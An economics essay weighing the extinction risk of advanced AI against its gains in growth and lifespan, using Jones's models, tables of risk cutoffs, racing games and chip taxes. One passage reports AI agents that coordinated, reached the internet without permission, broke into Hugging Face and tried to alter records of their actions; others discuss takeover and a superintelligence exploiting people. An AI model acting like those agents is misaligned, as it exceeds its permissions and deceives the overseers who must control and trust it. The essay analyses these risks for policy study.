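Doubling life expectancy doubles welfare if humanity survives, so the cutoff, the highest risk of extinction worth accepting, is 50 per cent. Longer lives can therefore justify an enormous risk without endless population growth, but a cutoff as high as 91 per cent requires lifespans to more than double.

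Both results assume that medicine would never achieve the same gains without AI. If ordinary research would also double lifespans, but a century later, then AI helps only people born in the next 100 years. The highest acceptable risk is then 50/H, where H is the number of years humanity would otherwise survive. This is 0.5 per cent if H is 10,000, and 25 per cent if other dangers would end humanity in 200 years anyway. Caring about the distant future therefore supports taking a large risk only if the benefit is unattainable without AI or humanity would not survive long without it.

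### Whose lives count

On the total view, a good life adds value to the world whoever lives it, so extinction is bad partly because it prevents billions of good lives. Adhami, Bils and colleagues apply this view to economic growth in *Population and Welfare* (2024). They find that, across countries since 1960, a 1 per cent increase in population has added as much to social welfare as an increase of nearly 3 per cent in consumption per person.

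Others think that morality is about making things better for people, and that someone who never exists has lost nothing. They can use Jones's model by leaving out births. If people alive today discount their own later years by 1 per cent a year, and 1 per cent of them die each year, the effective discount rate is 2 per cent, the same as in Jones's main calculation. The cutoffs are therefore also the same, at 7.1 per cent for wealth alone and 30.4 per cent with mortality halved.

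A total utilitarian gets the same numbers if the birth rate is 1 per cent and society discounts the future at 2 per cent, because the heavier discounting exactly offsets the births. The two views still disagree completely about whether unborn people matter.

If people alive today don't discount their later years, the cutoffs become 4.8 and 52 per cent. Ignoring future generations can therefore make someone willing to risk a great deal for a longer life, but not for wealth.

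### Whether extinction is worse than separate deaths

The lecture *How to value a person's life* argues that deaths are bad in proportion to their number, and risks in proportion to their probability. On this view, which Jones's model also assumes but many people reject, a 10 per cent chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 800 million people.

Future generations are one reason to think a 10 per cent chance of extinction is worse than 800 million separate deaths. After the separate deaths, the survivors could have children and the population might recover. Jones's model rules this out because its birth rate is constant, so a population that loses a tenth of its members remains a tenth smaller forever. With recovery, the separate deaths would mean a loss of about 32 billion years of life, if each person had 40 years left. If humanity would otherwise continue at its present size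 for 10,000 years, a 10 per cent chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 8 trillion years of life, 250 times as much.

Extinction would also end every language, tradition and unfinished project, whereas survivors of a smaller disaster could continue them. That gives even someone who places no weight on unborn people a reason to consider extinction especially bad.

The effect on the cutoff is easy to calculate. Let G be the proportional gain in welfare if AI succeeds, and suppose that extinction is k times as bad as Jones assumes. The cutoff is then

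δ* = G/(G + k)

With 10 per cent growth and γ at 2, G is 0.05, or 0.41 if AI also halves mortality.

| How bad extinction is (k) | Growth only | Growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Jones) | 4.9% | 29% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 4% |

Someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as the individual deaths of everyone alive should reject even a 5 per cent risk of it in return for doubled lifespans.

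### Why rich and poor would choose differently

Poorer people can reasonably accept more risk than richer people for the same growth, even if both value their lives equally. Courard-Hauri and Lauer argue in *Taking "All Men Are Created Equal" Seriously* that richer people pay more for safety because they value an extra dollar less.

The next table applies Jones's yes-or-no model to people with different incomes. Each has a γ of 2 and expects AI to raise their consumption growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year.

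| Consumption today | Cutoff, growth only | Cutoff, growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 10% | 33% |
| $40,000 (US average) | 4.9% | 29% |
| $80,000 | 2.4% | 27% |
| $160,000 | 1.2% | 26% |

If AI brings only growth, the poorest group accepts eight times as much risk as the richest. This difference nearly disappears if AI also saves lives, because all the groups value a longer life about equally.

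Society can't give each person their preferred level of extinction risk, so it has to combine their answers somehow. Take a society in which half the people consume $20,000 and half consume $60,000, and AI brings only growth. The poorer half would accept a 10 per cent risk and the richer half 3.2 per cent. The cutoff for society depends on the rule:

- Adding up everyone's utility, as a utilitarian would, gives 6.6 per cent.
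- Adding up what people would pay, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, gives 3.9 per cent, because richer people offer more dollars for the same gain in utility.
- Requiring everyone's consent gives 3.2 per cent. This rule suits people who think nobody may impose a risk of death on others without their agreement.

A 5 per cent risk is therefore acceptable under the first rule and unacceptable under the other two, even though the assumptions about AI are the same. Using the average person's consumption gives 4.9 per cent, which matches none of the three rules.

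Differences in γ are harder to combine, because society would first have to decide how to compare the utilities of people with different values of γ.

### Where opposing views support the same policy

The last table compares four views of an AI that brings a singularity, with γ at 2 and a fixed range of goods.

| View | Cutoff, wealth only | Cutoff, wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count, and they discount later years by 1% | 7.1% | 30% |
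| Only people alive today count, and they don't discount | 4.8% | 52% |
| Everyone counts, with low discounting, and only AI can lengthen lives | 3.1% | 91% |
| Everyone counts equally for 10,000 years, and ordinary medicine catches up after a century | Under 0.1% | About 0.5% |

Under all four views, a 10 per cent risk is not worth taking for wealth alone, though someone with nearly logarithmic utility would accept it. If AI also lengthens lives, a 20 per cent risk is worth taking under the first three views but not the fourth. People who care only about the living can therefore agree with some of those who care most about the future.

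The third and fourth views both give great weight to future generations. They disagree mainly because one expects ordinary medicine to catch up and the other doesn't, which is a question of fact.

The disagreement also shrinks when society can wait. If a 20 per cent risk would halve with each year of safety work, even Bostrom's calculation for people alive today favours a delay of 2.6 years. Someone who gives future generations full weight would want to wait at least as long, so both sides would oppose an immediate launch. They should also both support safety measures that require little sacrifice.

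## Whether the gains and the danger come from the same systems, and who bears them

Jones assumes in his models that the same AI raises growth and might kill everyone, and that everyone shares the gains equally. Trammell and Korinek note that people on both sides of the debate use AI's potential to raise growth as a rough measure of its potential to do damage, and Trammell and Korinek consider this reasonable. But the danger may arrive before the growth, and the people who decide how fast to build AI may gain far more from it than others who face the same danger.

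### Why the danger could come first

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. Large gains require machines to take over the vast majority of the tasks that hold back production, but someone may need to break only one link to do great harm. His example is a criminal who uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

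The weak-link equation shows how unequal the two effects can be. The table applies it to a task that makes up 2 per cent of spending, roughly software's share.

| What happens to the task | Change in total output, σ = 0.5 | Change in total output, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes free and unlimited | +2% | +0.9% |
| Its output falls by half | −2% | −3% |
| Its output falls by 90% | −15% | −51% |
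| Its output falls by 99% | −66% | −95% |

When tasks are poorer substitutes for each other, the economy gains less from improving one of them and loses more when one fails. Economists who expect bottlenecks to keep growth slow therefore have more reason to worry about sabotage. The losses would shrink as people repaired the damage or found a way around it, and even a collapse in output would fall short of extinction.

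If the danger comes first, society should also accept less of it. Jones's yes-or-no model assumes that growth rises to 10 per cent immediately. The next table uses his equation, with γ at 2, to find the highest acceptable extinction risk when the danger is immediate but the gains start later. (Jones doesn't make this calculation.)

| Years until the gains begin | Growth only | Growth and half the mortality |
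|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 20 | 2.3% | 21% |
| 40 | 1.0% | 15% |

A long delay is plausible if Jones is right about weak links. In slides from February 2026, Jones says growth could explode, "but slowly".

An attack has weak links too, because someone who wants to release a new virus has to succeed at every step, from design to production to release. Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, and concluded that biological weapons are hard to make and that AI may change this less in the near term than people expect. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei's opposite concern that few people who want to kill millions have the skill to do it, and that AI could give them that skill. The article adds that such warnings rest on limited evidence.

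How much AI helps an attacker depends on the steps it can't do. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and an amateur has a 50 per cent chance at each, so the whole attack succeeds about once in 1,000 tries. If AI makes nine of the steps certain, the attack succeeds half the time. But if the remaining step is laboratory work at which amateurs succeed only once in 100 tries, help with the other nine can't raise the chance of success above 1 per cent.

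Even a small chance of success per attempt could be too high if many people try. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compares widely available AI to giving 8 billion people a red button. If one person in 100 million pressed it and each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, there would be a 55 per cent chance of at least one success. These numbers are invented, and a successful attack might still leave many survivors.

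### Software explosions and automated factories

Jones worries about bad actors and also about AI as an "alien intelligence" whose goals people can't be sure of. The second danger may depend on a different kind of progress.

Trammell and Korinek contrast a software-only explosion, driven by automated research, with the automation of physical production. A software explosion could be fast and hard to see in economic statistics. Automated production would let AI systems act on the material world without human help.

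Jones's claim that the gains and the danger arrive together is more convincing for an AI takeover than for misuse by people. After a software explosion, AI might help someone design a virus years before it raised growth much. But an AI that planned ahead and needed to keep running would have a reason not to kill everyone at that stage, because it would still need people to run its power stations and make its chips. Once machines can do all this work, that reason disappears, and growth can also become explosive.

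Some of the gains may also come from less dangerous systems. The Conversable Economist post on Jones's essay points out that AI is good at well-defined problems that draw on a large body of knowledge, and that medical research has many such problems.

If narrower medical AI would halve mortality anyway, the more dangerous system adds only growth, and the highest risk society should accept falls from 29 to 4.3 per cent. Nobody knows how much of the medical gain narrower systems could deliver.

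### If AI spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow adoption to limit both the gains and the danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy because people and organisations have to change how they work. They expect it to spread most slowly where mistakes could be disastrous, since an AI would have to prove reliable in less important work long before anyone let it make critical decisions.

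Jones shares their view of the gains. In his San Francisco talk, he says electricity and computers took decades to raise output because firms had to redesign factories and reorganise work to use them.

Slow adoption limits the danger less than it limits the gains, because some of the danger doesn't depend on adoption. Criminals won't wait for approval before using a new system, as a hospital might. Developers also use their systems internally before anyone else can.

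Chan and colleagues describe how, in 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on hacking tests coordinated through a makeshift message board. They got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to alter the records of their own actions. This shows that AI agents can escape a test environment and do unauthorised damage before any customer has adopted them. However, OpenAI had given them hacking tasks, and nothing in this account suggests that they aimed to kill people or could have kept running without human help. The incident makes loss of control more believable, but we can't estimate the likelihood of extinction from it.

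Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for dangers that require control of physical infrastructure. Society can also use the time to build defences, although these may not keep pace with the threats. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to stay balanced more easily in computer security than in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

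### Whether a superintelligence would keep people alive

An AI with harmful goals might still find people useful. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. He considers four situations, most of them worse for people than the one before:

- **Governments can punish theft.** The superintelligence buys the zinc, as long as punishing it costs people less than putting up with the theft.
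- **Governments can't punish it, but people can move to a rival superintelligence.** It takes only part of their zinc so that they stay.
- **People can't leave.** It taxes them and leaves enough for them to keep producing.
- **It has only one chance to take anything.** People produce only what they need to survive unless it pays them in advance, so a patient superintelligence pays.

When people can't leave, the superintelligence prefers taxing them to taking everything if

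f · (S − s) ≥ S − T

S is what it gets this year if it takes everything, s is what it then gets in each later year, and T is the yearly tax it could collect instead. Its patience, f, is how much it values next year's zinc relative to this year's. If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, it chooses the tax when f is at least two thirds.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. In his model, the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. He therefore warns that designing AI to care only about the short term could backfire.

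The argument depends on s being small. If the superintelligence could put its own machines on people's land and get 60 a year, more than the tax of 40, it would take everything no matter how patient it was. Patience might even make matters worse, because a patient superintelligence has more reason to invest in replacing people.

Thompson replies that people would have a comparative advantage in simple work because the superintelligence's computing power would be more valuable for harder problems, even if it did everything better. But this assumes that computing power stays scarce. If machines can build more machines, the superintelligence can make extra ones for the simple work. People might also earn too little to live on, since wages can fall to zero when people and machines compete for a fixed supply of land.

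The protection Thompson describes is therefore weakest in the fully automated economy, where growth is fastest. He briefly considers a self-sufficient superintelligence and suggests that people could pay it to do less harm. They would need something it wants and a way to make it keep its promise.

Survival under such a ruler might not be worth much either. Thompson argues that a superintelligence that enslaved people would still provide healthcare and education if that raised their output. But even a 5 per cent loss of survivors' welfare would cancel the gain from fast growth. Thompson gives some reason to lower the estimated chance of extinction, but no reason to think that people would benefit from taking the risk.

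### Private gains and shared danger

Even if society as a whole should refuse a risk, some people may do well by taking it. Under Jones's stopping rule with v at 6, someone whose consumption grows by 10 per cent a year accepts a yearly risk of up to 1.7 per cent. Someone whose consumption grows by 50 per cent accepts up to 8.3 per cent. (Jones doesn't calculate these private limits, but they follow from his rule.)

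Suppose 2 per cent of people get the 50 per cent growth and everyone else gets nothing. If all of them start with the same consumption, average consumption grows by 1 per cent, which justifies a yearly risk of only 0.17 per cent. If the winners decide, they accept a risk 50 times as high.

Founders of AI companies are already rich, though, which should make them more careful. With γ at 2, someone with ten times the average American's consumption has a v of 69 and would accept at most a 0.7 per cent risk for 50 per cent growth. With logarithmic utility, the limit is still 6 per cent. Money may not be the main motive, and Jones suggests that a developer might also hope to become the most famous person in history.

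People who live on wages may face the danger without the gains, because full automation could reduce the labour share to zero. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent and a v of 6, workers need at least 6 per cent more consumption each year to make the risk worthwhile. If AI raises average consumption by 10 per cent and everyone starts with the same consumption, each worker must receive at least three fifths of the average gain. Jones thinks an economy that rich could afford to share, but he calls whether it would a question of politics, not economics. He also notes that his 25 per cent cutoff for AI that doubles lifespans applies if everyone is identical. People who couldn't get the new treatments would accept much less risk.

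### Why rivals race

Jones compares competition between AI companies to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best individual choice leaves them all worse off. He imagines a company head who would like to slow down for safety but expects competitors to continue.

In a small model with invented numbers, each of five companies can race or stop. If nobody races, everyone's welfare is 100. Each company that races adds a 1 per cent chance of extinction. All the racing companies are equally likely to win, and the winner's welfare rises by 10 per cent.

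| Who races | Expected welfare of a racing company | Expected welfare of everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 100 |
| One company | 108.9 | 99 |
| Four companies | 98.5 | 96.1 |
| All five | 97.0 | 95.1 |

A company is better off racing whatever the others do. If the other four race, for example, joining them raises its expected welfare from 96.1 to 97.0. But when all five race, each is worse off than if none had. The public loses even more because it shares the risk without getting any of the prize.

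In this model, each company will race if doing so adds a risk of less than about 2 per cent. The five acting together would race only if each added less than 0.4 per cent. This gap grows with the number of companies competing for the same prize.

Jones also imagines that each company head thinks they care more about safety than the others do. A careful company that adds a 1 per cent risk makes the world safer by racing if it keeps a rival with a 2 per cent risk from finishing first, but not every company can be safer than its rivals.

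Governments may have an even stronger reason to race. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals might threaten or attack a country to prevent this. A government that fears destruction by a rival weighs one threat to its people's lives against another, so it may accept far more risk than it would for extra income.

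### Changing the incentives

A company that had to pay for all the risk it created would have a reason to be as careful as society would like. But nobody could sue after extinction, and few companies could pay the amounts involved. At $10 million per life, a 0.1 percentage point increase in extinction risk costs Americans alive today about $3.4 trillion.

Courts can punish developers for smaller accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers. That gives them a reason to contain their systems better, but it lowers extinction risk only if the same precautions work against more capable AI. Taxes like those Acemoglu and Lensman propose could charge developers in advance, if governments could estimate the danger well enough to set the rate.

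Jones would instead tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. He suggests a tax of ten times the price, because buyers already pay so much that a 10 per cent tax would probably change little. A much lower rate would raise enough money for the research. Jones considers $100 billion a year easy to justify for safety, and that is about 13 per cent of the capital spending that forecasters expect from the five largest technology companies in 2026. It is also a hundred times what he guesses is spent on AI safety now, about $1 billion a year.

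The very high tax is meant to slow AI down, but it would also delay medical advances. It would do less to prevent a software explosion, since companies could keep improving software on chips they already own, and more expensive chips would give them more reason to.

Jones believes that AI companies would agree to slow down if each could verify that the others were doing the same. Many people object that China would continue. He replies that negotiations between two countries resemble nuclear arms control, and that China doesn't want to kill everyone either. Outside experts with access to the laboratories could check that both countries were taxing chips heavily.

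Software progress would be harder to check than chip purchases. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their algorithms are improving, and any incidents involving internal systems. Such reports could help countries verify an agreement, though rivals would have to trust that the reports were accurate.

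Some safety measures barely reduce growth. Protecting essential services from attack, for example, doesn't require slowing AI down. In the weak-link example with σ at 0.3, total output falls by 51 per cent if the essential task loses 90 per cent of its output, but by only 3 per cent if defenders limit that loss to 50 per cent. Such protection helps against sabotage, but much less against a superintelligence that can get around the defences.

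Research on controlling AI itself is more likely to compete with progress, because both need computing power. Suppose a company moves a fifth of its computing power to safety research, which slows its other research by a fifth. A system that would have taken five years then takes six and a quarter. Suppose also that this system would bring a singularity with a 5 per cent risk of extinction, and that γ is 2. The delay is then worthwhile if the safety research lowers the risk by at least about 0.2 percentage points. If the system would also halve mortality, the risk has to fall by about 0.8 points.
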